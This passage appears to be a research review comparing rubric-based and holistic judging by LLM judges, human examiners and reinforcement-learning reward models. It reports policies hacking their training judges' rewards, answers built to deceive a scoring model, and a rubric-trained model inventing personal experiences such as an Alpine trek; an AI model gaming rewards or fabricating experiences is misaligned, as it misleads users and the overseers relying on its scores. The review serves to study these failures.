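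Even rubrics written by experts can work less well than direct comparison. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers either scored them with expert rubrics or chose the better of two documents without a rubric. The document intended to be better was preferred in 66.9% of direct comparisons but scored higher in only 54.2% of rubric comparisons, with ties counted as half. Eight LLM judges also did better with direct comparisons. GPT-5.4's ranking of the quality levels correlated with the lawyers' at 0.375 when both compared documents directly and at 0.200 when both used rubrics.

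About three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties, so most criteria did not capture the differences in depth and nuance that the prompts had created. Length accounts for some of the advantage of direct comparison. When Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length, although a more thorough legal document may need to be longer. The study also used rubrics to score only one document at a time, so it does not separate the effect of using a rubric from the effect of scoring documents individually. On RubricBench, judges used the rubric while comparing two answers, which may be a better way to use a rubric.

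### Yes/no criteria in long reports and coding records

In RubricBench, where the answers are fairly short, writing the criteria was harder than applying them. Applying them becomes harder when the evidence is spread over a long document. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,458 yes/no criteria for the work of AI agents. About two-thirds concern research reports averaging 7,100 tokens. The rest concern records of coding sessions, which average 49,400 tokens and include commands, failed attempts and repairs.

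One criterion is whether the assistant avoids quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions to the user. In a simplified example, a user asks for a secret key, and the assistant refuses, citing a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is clear, but the judge considered the more obvious question of whether the assistant had protected the key, and answered "yes". The right answer was "no", because the assistant had revealed the hidden rule.

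Two groups of annotators labelled every criterion independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, and Peng and colleagues resolved the disagreements. Against the final labels, the annotators had a balanced accuracy of 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding records. The best judges did about as well, with Gemini-3.1 Pro scoring 94.7% on reports and GPT-5.4 scoring 89.4% on coding. Most judges did noticeably worse on coding than on reports. Qwen3.5-27B scored 89.8% on reports but 74.0% on coding, and 64.7% on criteria about tool use, which can require checking every relevant command in the record.

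These figures are higher than those Pan and colleagues reported for much shorter answers, mainly because Pan and colleagues kept only criteria that judges had disputed. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including any that depended on personal preference. Their results therefore show how well judges check definite requirements, not criteria such as "the tone is warm."

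The judges erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion, or by adding requirements that the criterion did not contain, such as a particular wording. On coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini-3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were sometimes too lenient. Leniency was also the main error in *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions. Its judge agreed with one human reviewer on 89.5% of yes/no criteria and with another on 87.0%, while the two reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%.

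Telling a judge to be stricter did not reliably help. On a fifth of the coding criteria, a strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Judging several criteria in one call had small, mixed effects on research reports, but on coding, every judge did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. The length of the material may therefore help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether to judge criteria separately.

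Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments by the same judge helped, mostly within the first three to five votes. More votes could not correct a mistake that the judge made every time. A vote among different models might correct more of these mistakes, because those of the three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding. Rao and Callison-Burch found far more shared errors on criteria with ordered levels, where judges mostly rated qualities such as helpfulness. If the difference comes from the type of criterion, combining judges will help more with definite requirements than with matters of taste.

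## What human examiners found with checklists and overall ratings

Schools and medical examiners had to choose between separate criteria and an overall verdict decades before AI judges existed. Their research distinguishes two things a rubric might improve. Reliability is how consistent scores are, for instance whether two raters give the same performance the same mark. Validity is whether the scores track the quality the examiner means to measure. Scores can be reliable without being valid, since raters who graded condolence letters by counting words would agree perfectly but learn almost nothing about which letter was better. But unreliable scores can't be very valid, because a mark that depends heavily on who gave it can't closely track the quality of the work.

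Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare marks with something outside the marking, such as a candidate's years of training. The usual setting is the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* (2024) describes an exam in which candidates rotate through about ten short stations and each station gives every candidate the same task, often with a simulated patient. The examiner may tick off actions on a checklist, such as asking about allergies, or use a global rating scale, which has several levels and covers the whole performance or broad parts of it.

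### Surgeons marking the same procedures

In *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales* (1998), Regehr, MacRae and colleagues tested 53 surgical residents with one to six years of postgraduate training. The residents carried out procedures on bench models at eight 15-minute stations. Two qualified surgeons marked them at each station. One completed a checklist for that procedure and then a global rating scale, while the other used only the global scale.

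The global ratings were more consistent from station to station. The study measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which for k stations is

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the station variances / variance of the total scores).

Alpha is high when the same residents do well at station after station. It was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.85 for the global scale alone and 0.89 for the global scale after a checklist. The checklist examination would have needed about 12 stations to reach 0.85 and 17 to reach 0.89, according to the standard formula for lengthening a test, if the extra stations resembled the original eight.

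This consistency does not prove validity, because a resident with a confident manner might impress the surgeons at every station, which would also raise alpha. Regehr and colleagues therefore tested how well the marks predicted the residents' level of training. Checklist scores alone explained 58.4% of the variation. Adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71.1%, so those ratings contained information about skill that the checklists had missed. The pattern was very similar when the researchers used the marks to predict independent evaluations of the operative outcomes, which a confident manner would not improve.

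Completing a checklist first did not make the surgeons' global ratings more reliable or valid. Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing whether working through criteria improves an overall verdict. But it does not measure anything comparable to what a language model gains from reasoning. All the surgeons were free to think before marking, and the experiment varied the form they filled in, not how much they reasoned. The other studies of human examiners have the same limit. They can show whether a set of criteria captures the quality of a performance, but not whether an AI judge should reason before applying those criteria.

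### Checklists and global scales across 45 studies

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) found 45 studies that had used both instruments to assess the same skill in simulations. The studies covered 1,819 trainees, with a median of 27 per study. The table gives the pooled reliability figures, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

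| Type of consistency | Checklists | Global scales |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 (0.75–0.85) | 0.78 (0.71–0.83) |
| Between items on the form | 0.66 (0–0.84) | 0.92 (0.84–0.95) |
| Between stations | 0.69 (0.56–0.77) | 0.80 (0.73–0.85) |

Raters agreed about equally well using checklists and overall ratings, so yes/no questions had no clear advantage in agreement, where one would most expect it. The checklists' reliability of 0.81 is high, which does not support the older criticism that checklists only look objective. It may be higher than in an ordinary examination, because many studies deliberately mixed beginners with experienced trainees, and a wide spread of ability raises reliability. A narrow spread of marks lowered reliability for the essays in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*.

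The global scales' lead on the other two measures is harder to interpret. Studies with several stations nearly always used the same global scale throughout but a new checklist at each station, which could make the checklists look less consistent. Scores may also differ between items for good reason, since many checklists covered several kinds of competence and a trainee can be good at one and poor at another. Very high consistency between items could also be a halo effect.

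Checklists and global scales were usually about equally valid, judged by how well their scores separated levels of training and predicted other measures of performance. When they differed, the global scale was usually better. Scores from the two correlated at 0.76, but the same rater completed both forms in 39 of the 45 studies, so one set of marks could have influenced the other.

The word "global" is also misleading. The global scales had six items on average, compared with 19 for the checklists, and of the 40 studies that described the scales' levels, 23 tied them to observable behaviour. In the terms used for AI judges, most of these scales were rubrics with ordered levels, not holistic judgments. Excluding the studies that used a single overall rating left the results much the same. The review therefore mostly compares many narrow yes/no questions with a few broader graded ones, and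 provides much less evidence on whether examiners need criteria at all.

### Where checklists worked and where they failed

How well raters agree on a checklist depends heavily on what they have to judge. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* (2022) reports agreement of 0.99 between raters on a 22-item checklist for surgical scrubbing, gowning and gloving, a fixed routine in which an observer can see whether each step happened. The checklist also distinguished novices from more experienced staff. Agreement was much lower in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (2014), where raters used a checklist to judge whether residents' actions in an emergency were "correct" (0.30) and "timely" (0.39).

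The emergency-care study also compared residents' marks with their scores on a written knowledge test. Checklist marks correlated with test scores at 0.14, which was not significant, and global ratings at 0.27. With 142 residents, the difference could easily be due to chance, and a knowledge test is an imperfect measure of practical skill.

Graded checklist items may capture some of the information that yes/no items lose. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (2013) tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound, and both its "checklist" and its global scale distinguished levels of expertise. The proposed explanation is that each checklist item was scored on five points instead of two. *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation* (2026) used both a checklist and a global scale to test a model for practising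 breast reconstruction. Experts scored about 1.5 standard deviations above novices on the global scale but only half a standard deviation above them on the checklist. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the global scale distinguished expertise better.

A stronger objection is that checklists can penalise expertise. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues raised this objection in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999), which concerned the diagnosis of mental disorders. An experienced doctor may reach the right diagnosis with fewer questions but lose a mark for each one left out, so a student who asks everything on the list can score higher. Ilgen and colleagues' more favourable results do not answer this objection, because nearly all of their studies concerned technical tasks such as surgery and endoscopy.

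Adding up the ticks also means that a candidate can miss something essential and still pass the station by collecting many other marks, as *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* points out. HealthBench's negative points are one way to reduce that risk. According to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, doctors who write checklists often disagree about which items to include and how much each should count.

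### Inexperienced raters

A checklist may help a novice examiner more than an expert, who already knows what to look for. Ilgen and colleagues suggest that checklists guide raters who are less familiar with a task and may reduce the training they need, but say this needs further study. The surgeons in the 1998 experiment were all qualified, so it did not test how a checklist affects beginners.

In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) had six novices and six experts mark videos of the same 12 students. The study is a weak test of whether checklists help novices more than experts. All the novices came from one veterinary school and all the experts from another, so the effects of experience and school are mixed together. Every rater also completed the checklist before the global scale. A better test would randomly assign novices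 and experts to one form or the other. Without such a test, human examiners provide only a loose parallel to the larger benefit that smaller AI judges seem to get from rubrics.

### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Education researchers often cite a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby as evidence that rubrics make marking more reliable. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, likewise found that rubrics can lead raters to interpret students' work in relatively similar ways, but called for more rigorous research and more attention to validity.

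Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that many pieces of work would get one grade when marked by separate criteria and another when marked as a whole, even if markers made no mistakes, so more reliable marking would not remove the main problem. The argument applies to open-ended work such as essays, designs and performances. Sadler exempts tasks whose criteria cover every aspect of quality, such as designing a method for solving a class of problems, where markers can test whether the method works, how efficient it is and how it copes with difficult cases. These tasks closely resemble the verifiable tasks on which AI judges gain most from reasoning.

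Sadler argues that any list of criteria is a sample. Rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while a collection that Sadler assembled from published lists had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Some works will stand out for a quality that is not on the list. Experts may recognise other qualities that they can't put into words, so no list could include them. Under Sadler's test, a list is sufficient only if nobody can find an outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but not good.

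A weighted sum also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, even when the work barely addresses the task. Expert markers may instead require a minimum on every criterion, or let one exceptional strength outweigh several faults. Criteria can matter in combination, too. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and a weighted sum leaves out any effect a pair has beyond its two separate scores.

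Adding up criterion scores can also hide disagreement between raters. With six yes/no criteria, there are 20 ways to score three, so two raters can both award three while disagreeing on every criterion. Sadler observes that markers often agree on a grade but differ about the criteria. The AI judges that Cao and colleagues studied showed the reverse pattern, agreeing on the criteria but differing on the overall verdict. The two findings are compatible because the result for AI judges covers only cases where the overall verdicts differed.

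Sadler also doubts that markers use rubrics as intended. They tend to form an overall view while reading and fill in the criteria afterwards, and some adjust the separate marks until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves. High agreement on totals may therefore show only that markers had similar overall impressions.

### How strong the objection is

In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) examined 93 passages from 27 publications and found that, with few exceptions, the empirical support for the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Sadler's observations are open to the same objection, since they were refined in conversations with academics and don't include a count of how often the two methods disagree.

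Panadero and Jonsson also object that critics often assume rubrics are only for grading. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, which summarises their review, reports that the remaining criticisms largely disappear when teachers use rubrics to give feedback during learning. This is a good defence of rubrics in classrooms, but it gives little support for using them with AI judges, which mainly produce scores and preferences.

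A better defence of preset criteria for grading is that overall judgments also have serious faults, as Sadler concedes. Markers tire, drift towards leniency or severity, and let the previous piece of work or their knowledge of the student affect the grade. Sadler compares preset criteria with overall judgment "properly done", but examiners have to choose between the two as people actually practise them.

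An incomplete rubric can be more accurate than an overall judgment when a single inconsistent marker does the grading, but less accurate when a panel's marks are averaged. Suppose, for illustration, that a rubric's omissions typically put a mark off by 4 points and the marker's inconsistency adds an independent error of 3. The typical combined error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. An overall judgment that omits nothing but has an inconsistency of 6 points is worse. If four markers work independently and the examiner averages their marks, the error from inconsistency halves. The overall judgment's error then falls to 3 points, but the rubric's falls only to about 4.3, because all four markers share its omissions.

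Evidence has to settle which case applies, and Sadler argues that essays have no independent measure of quality to check against. The surgical studies do have outside measures, namely training levels and operative outcomes. The 1998 experiment favoured global ratings, as Sadler's argument would predict, but across Ilgen and colleagues' 45 studies, checklists and global ratings usually performed about equally. Most of the global scales also had preset items of their own, so their successes are better evidence for using fewer and broader criteria than for using none.

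## Training models with rubric scores as the reward

In most of the studies so far, a judge scored existing answers, and its mistakes affected only the scores. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers from the model being trained, called the policy, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judge has to rank tens of thousands of these answers while the policy keeps adapting to its scores.

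A judge's mistakes therefore do more harm in training than in evaluation. A judge that overrates confident prose will give some benchmark answers the wrong score, but if its scores are the reward, the policy will learn to sound confident. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that imperfect scoring adds noise to an evaluation, while a systematic error in training becomes an incentive.

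### How scores change the policy

Most of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to one prompt, often 8 or 16, and the judge gives each a reward. The method then calculates

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four versions of the message to the friend with diabetes score 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75. Their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If the judge scored all four 0.2 too high, the advantages would be the same, so being equally lenient with every answer does no harm.

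Small differences in reward can do a lot of harm, however. If the rewards are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last answer gets an advantage of 1.7, even if the extra hundredth is noise. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training goes wrong mainly because the reward cannot separate excellent answers from merely great ones.

If every response in a group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Equal rewards are common when the reward is just pass or fail. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that a policy with a 10% chance of success on each of eight attempts will fail all eight 43% of the time. In their small experiment on rewriting search queries, 6.5% of groups had differing rewards under a pass/fail reward, compared with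 44% under a graded reward that combined a rubric with automatic measures of retrieval. So a rubric can help training just by producing more distinct scores, even if they are no more accurate.

### Rubrics as Rewards, step by step

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, each with a reference answer. Working from each question and its reference answer, GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

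One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 units, then recommends giving only about 150 at first. One essential criterion is therefore that the response recommends about 150 units over four hours. The judge doesn't have to work out the dose itself, as with the date in RocketEval's checklist.

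The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them in one of two ways. In the explicit version, it judged each criterion separately, and the score was the weighted share of criteria met, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. In the implicit version, it read the whole rubric and rated the answer from 1 to 10. GRPO used the scores to update the policy over 300 steps with a batch size of 96, so GPT-4o-mini had to score at least 28,800 answers.

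Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on direct ratings from 1 to 10, with no rubric. The best rubric version scored up to 31% higher than these policies on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points.

The HealthBench result is less independent of the training setup than the GPQA-Diamond result, because HealthBench also uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. Part of the gain may come from the model learning what GPT-4o-mini marks as meeting a criterion. This is less likely on GPQA-Diamond, where questions have right answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

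### How much came from the reference answers

The rubric-based judge also had two advantages over the direct-rating judge: it had criteria, and those criteria contained information from a reference answer. A second experiment helps separate the effects of the two. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. In each condition below, the judge gave a single overall rating.

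| What the judge saw during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Showing the judge the reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. So about two-thirds of the full gain required no criteria. Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric condition significantly outperformed the reference-answer condition, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points.

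Rubrics that models wrote from reference answers did about as well as those written by people. On RubricBench, however, human-written rubrics were far better than those the judges wrote themselves. The reference answers probably explain much of the difference, since they contain points the rubric writer might otherwise overlook.

Reference answers also seem to have mattered more than the rubric writer's ability to reason. Without reference answers, policies trained on rubrics by o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 32.4%, while those trained on rubrics by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which have no thinking mode, scored 32.7% and 34.2%. When o3-mini had reference answers, the score rose to 35.9%. The models differ in more than reasoning, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect, but there is no sign that reasoning made up for the missing reference answers.

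Rubrics can also improve when the writer sees sample answers. Shen and colleagues trained policies with the split and filtered rubrics described earlier. They report that the reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B, compared with about 10 to 20% for two other kinds of rubric. Rewards from different rubrics may not be comparable, so the policies' improvement on two separate benchmarks is better evidence.

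### One overall rating beat the weighted sum

The implicit version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, produced the strongest results. Rubrics therefore seem to help more by describing what a good answer contains than by making the judge decide each criterion in isolation, since otherwise the explicit version should have done better. Even so, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats the weighted sum as the standard form of rubric-based training.

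The explicit version also depended on hand-chosen weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of decomposition. The wording of the pitfalls may have put it at a further disadvantage. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrased pitfalls positively, so that an answer earns credit for avoiding one. Yet one published medical pitfall is that the answer "does not mention" the risks of correcting acidosis too quickly. A formula that gave credit for meeting this criterion would reward an answer for leaving out the warning. A judge giving an overall rating could work out the intended meaning.

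Removing the pitfalls from the rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. A broad set of criteria therefore seems to have helped more than the weighting did.

Both versions give a whole answer one reward, which can be misleading when the answer contains many steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in those with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. A single reward reinforces or discourages all the steps in a solution, whether they are right or wrong. The paper's method has the judge link each criterion to a step and rewards the steps separately. For an 8-billion-parameter model,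 it raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.57 points over Rubrics as Rewards. Decomposition may therefore help more when the training procedure keeps the verdicts separate instead of adding them up.

### Smaller judges and judges that write only a number

Gunjal and colleagues repeated the medical training with judges of different sizes. The table gives the policies' scores in percent.

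| Judge during training | With rubric | Direct rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7 | 22.0 | 4.7 |

The smallest judge gained most from the rubric, but the 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing, so the table does not show a steady relationship between size and gain. A separate test without training gives more support for the idea that rubrics help smaller judges more. Judges scored about 3,000 pairs, each with a clinician-approved answer and a version that o3 had deliberately made worse. Rubrics improved accuracy at every size, and the smaller judges improved most.

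*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) uses the policy itself, rather than a separate judge, to score its answers against the rubric. This reduced the resources needed for training and improved performance on difficult tasks, though the experiments used only HealthBench.

Gunjal and colleagues' published prompts for both the implicit version and direct rating instruct the judge to return only a number. The gains from their rubrics therefore show that a rubric can help a judge that writes no reasoning, but not whether written reasoning would have helped it further.

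### Checklists for everyday instructions

A rubric can often include the answer to a medical or science question, but there is less to base a rubric on for everyday requests. At Apple, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues built checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots (*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, 2025). For each instruction, four small models of different sizes first wrote answers. Qwen2.5-72B then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each checklist item a weight from 0 to 100.

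The same 72-billion-parameter model served as the judge, scoring each answer on each item 25 times from 0 to 100. The method averaged these scores. When a program could check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains a certain word, the method also ran the program and averaged its result with the judge's score.

Before training began, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt, and the method kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. It then used direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better answer in each pair. Unlike in GRPO, the model wrote no new answers for the judge to score during training, so it had less chance to exploit the judge's mistakes.

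Viswanathan and colleagues also trained a policy with the same judge and the same 25 repeated scores, but without a checklist. The last column of the table shows the result of using Skywork, a reward model that other developers trained specifically to score answers.

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge, no checklist | Judge with checklist | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, lenient scoring of whole prompts | 75.0 | 73.0 | 77.3 | 75.8 |
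| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 33.4 | 37.1 | 41.5 |

The judge's scores improved the policy on all five benchmarks when the judge used the checklist, and made it slightly worse on all five when it did not. The programs do not explain the whole difference, since the FollowBench score was still 73.8 without them. The paper's title is too broad, because Skywork did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which contain general requests. The checklists did better on the three instruction-following benchmarks, but the gains were uneven. Under strict scoring of whole prompts, the IFEval result rose only from 72.5 to 72.6.

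One example shows how a judge without a checklist could give the policy a misleading reward. A user asked for a Spanish translation of a short greeting. One answer was a good translation, and the other was a jumble of fragments in several languages. Without a checklist, the judge gave both 100. With a checklist covering whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete, it gave them 95.2 and 0. The checking program also gave both full marks, so a fixed procedure is not always safer.

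Checklist items written from the instruction alone led to a score of 72.8 on FollowBench, compared with 75.3 for items written after seeing sample answers. But the two kinds did equally well on InFoBench.

Training with the checklist-based judge's scores improved instruction following more than the judge's accuracy would suggest. On RewardBench, it chose the better answer in 80.7% of Chat Hard pairs and 71.4% of safety pairs, compared with 89.9% and 93.0% for Skywork. Accuracy on a benchmark of answers from mixed sources may not measure how well a judge separates two answers from the same policy. This is a reason for caution about the earlier sections, where most results concern accuracy on fixed sets.

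In a smaller experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B on 321 instructions with expert checklists and tested it on 81 others. The number of test answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, and the average answer became a third shorter. So rewarding a model for meeting many criteria doesn't have to make its answers longer. The training score peaked in the third pass through the data and then fell.

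### Rubrics for writing style and empathy

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to much more clearly subjective work. The team, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, collected more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both together. Some rubrics covered a whole type of task and others a single prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples, first on instructions whose requirements a program or fixed rubric could check, and then on creative and emotional tasks.

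Huang and colleagues chose this order because training on one kind of task could hurt performance on the other. A model trained only on creativity and empathy lost 6.0 points on Collie and 5.9 on IFEval, two tests of instruction following. A model trained only on instruction following lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence. They call this the "seesaw effect" and describe the two stages as a practical compromise, not a definitive solution.

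The final model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. The model gained 4.1 points on creative writing and 6.2 on emotional intelligence, but lost 1.9 on IFEval. More than a third of the total gain came from Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing. The average gain on the other six benchmarks was 3.9 points. On tests of other abilities, the model gained 4.2 points on a 2024 mathematics competition but lost 4.3 on coding.

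*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) independently tested the released model and found similarly mixed results. The model did better on several open-ended benchmarks, especially Arena-Hard, but worse on IFEval and IFBench. These gains show that training with rubrics can work on subjective tasks. They don't show how much the rubrics contributed, because neither evaluation compares the model with one trained on the same prompts using rewards from a judge without rubrics.

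The published examples also show that taste is hard to write down. One rubric describes a "plain narrative" style, with short sentences, restrained emotion and no overly polished prose. The judge had to give a reason and a score from 1 to 5 for each of three broad qualities. When the trained model was asked about the time it had felt most alive, it described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps and included the line "My body was a symphony of ache", which many readers would not call plain or restrained.

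The original model had answered that it had no personal experiences and invited the user to share a story. The trained model's answer sounds more like a person, but it invents personal experiences. The style rubric rewards a feeling of authenticity and has no criterion for whether the story is true, and better reasoning about the listed criteria would not have added one.

### Fixed procedures for some criteria and a judge for the rest

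Developers of large models combine several kinds of reward. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on an open trillion-parameter model, describes a set of rubrics for subjective tasks and a reward system that also uses fixed rules, other models and tests that run code. The system can handle 40,000 requests at once. The report's account of the rubrics does not separate their effect from that of the other rewards.

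Yu and colleagues, at Huawei, choose a checking method for each criterion. Their questions are about images and may have an exact answer but also require a sensible explanation. If a criterion has a definite target, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a fixed procedure compares it with the target. If a criterion requires an understanding of meaning, a language model judges it and gives no, half or full credit. For the message to the friend with diabetes, a program would count the words and a judge would assess the warmth.

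The extracting model is not given the target value, because it might copy that value instead of extracting the one in the answer. Neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, because either might solve the problem itself and credit the answer with its own solution. Yu and colleagues also forbid rubric writers from turning a complex judgment into a yes/no value and then checking that value with a program. The program would just confirm the model's judgment, so the criterion would only appear verifiable.

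The scoring formula gives an answer no reward for its content if it fails any essential criterion, however well it does on the others. Medical checklists that just add up the ticks lack this safeguard.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three collections of problems and compared their method with rewarding only the final answer. The model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks before training. The average scores after training were as follows.

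| Training collection | Final answer only | Rubric with routing |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The rubrics added 0.8 to 1.7 points. For both methods, Yu and colleagues reported scores from the saved version of the model that did best on these same benchmarks, so all the figures may be a little high. The comparison shows how much the whole system improves on checking final answers, but not how much the routing contributes. Measuring that would require training another policy with a judge scoring every criterion.

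A separate audit isolates the effect of the fixed procedures, but it did not train a policy on the resulting scores. On ordinary answers, the scoring model was right about 95% of the time with or without the procedures, so average accuracy on those answers would not have revealed a difference. On answers that never stated a final choice, it wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time with the procedures and 15.1% without them. On answers designed to deceive it, the rates were 18.0% and 21.2%. These differences are modest, and each group had only 250 answers, but a policy can find such errors during training and repeat them.

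Criteria with definite answers were still open to manipulation when a fixed procedure checked them, because a language model had to extract the value being checked. On the deceptive answers, the full system wrongly gave credit on 21.4% of criteria with a fixed check and 13.7% of those that went to the judge. The two groups contain different criteria, so the judge's lower rate does not show that judges are harder to manipulate.

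The scoring model wrote reasoning for each criterion in both routes, and Yu and colleagues did not test it without that reasoning. Before training, its verdicts matched the combined labels of several stronger models on 71.7% of criteria. Training on examples raised this to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 95.0%.

### Rubrics against reasoning in the judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested whether a rubric could replace reasoning in a training judge. They treated gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort as the "gold-standard" judge. It scored about 164,000 answers to general instructions on a scale of 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores.

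The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and scores, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for closely matching those scores. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 other answers using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

In the rubric condition, gpt-oss-120b wrote criteria for each instruction, and a non-reasoning Qwen3-14B judge read them before giving its overall score. Before the judge was trained on the gold-standard scores, the rubrics raised its agreement from 41.73 to 60.90. After training, they raised it only from 87.82 to 89.72, probably because the judge had already learned from the scores much of what the rubrics contained. With rubrics, the trained judge did about as well as a smaller reasoning judge, Qwen3-8B,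 which reached 89.34 without them.

A rubric therefore looked like a good substitute for reasoning when measured by agreement. Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout training, they had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts to check whether its scores rose along with the judges' rewards.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | What happened to the policies |
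|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Hacked the reward |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Hacked the reward |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, high effort | 89.34 | Scored highly with gpt-oss-120b |
| 4B, imitated reasoning, high effort | 85.94 | Scored highly with gpt-oss-120b |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Hacked the reward |

Reward hacking here means that the policies scored nearly the maximum with the judge used to train them but poorly when gpt-oss-120b judged them. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed this but did not prevent it. A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have picked the one with rubrics, and the policies trained with that judge also hacked the reward.

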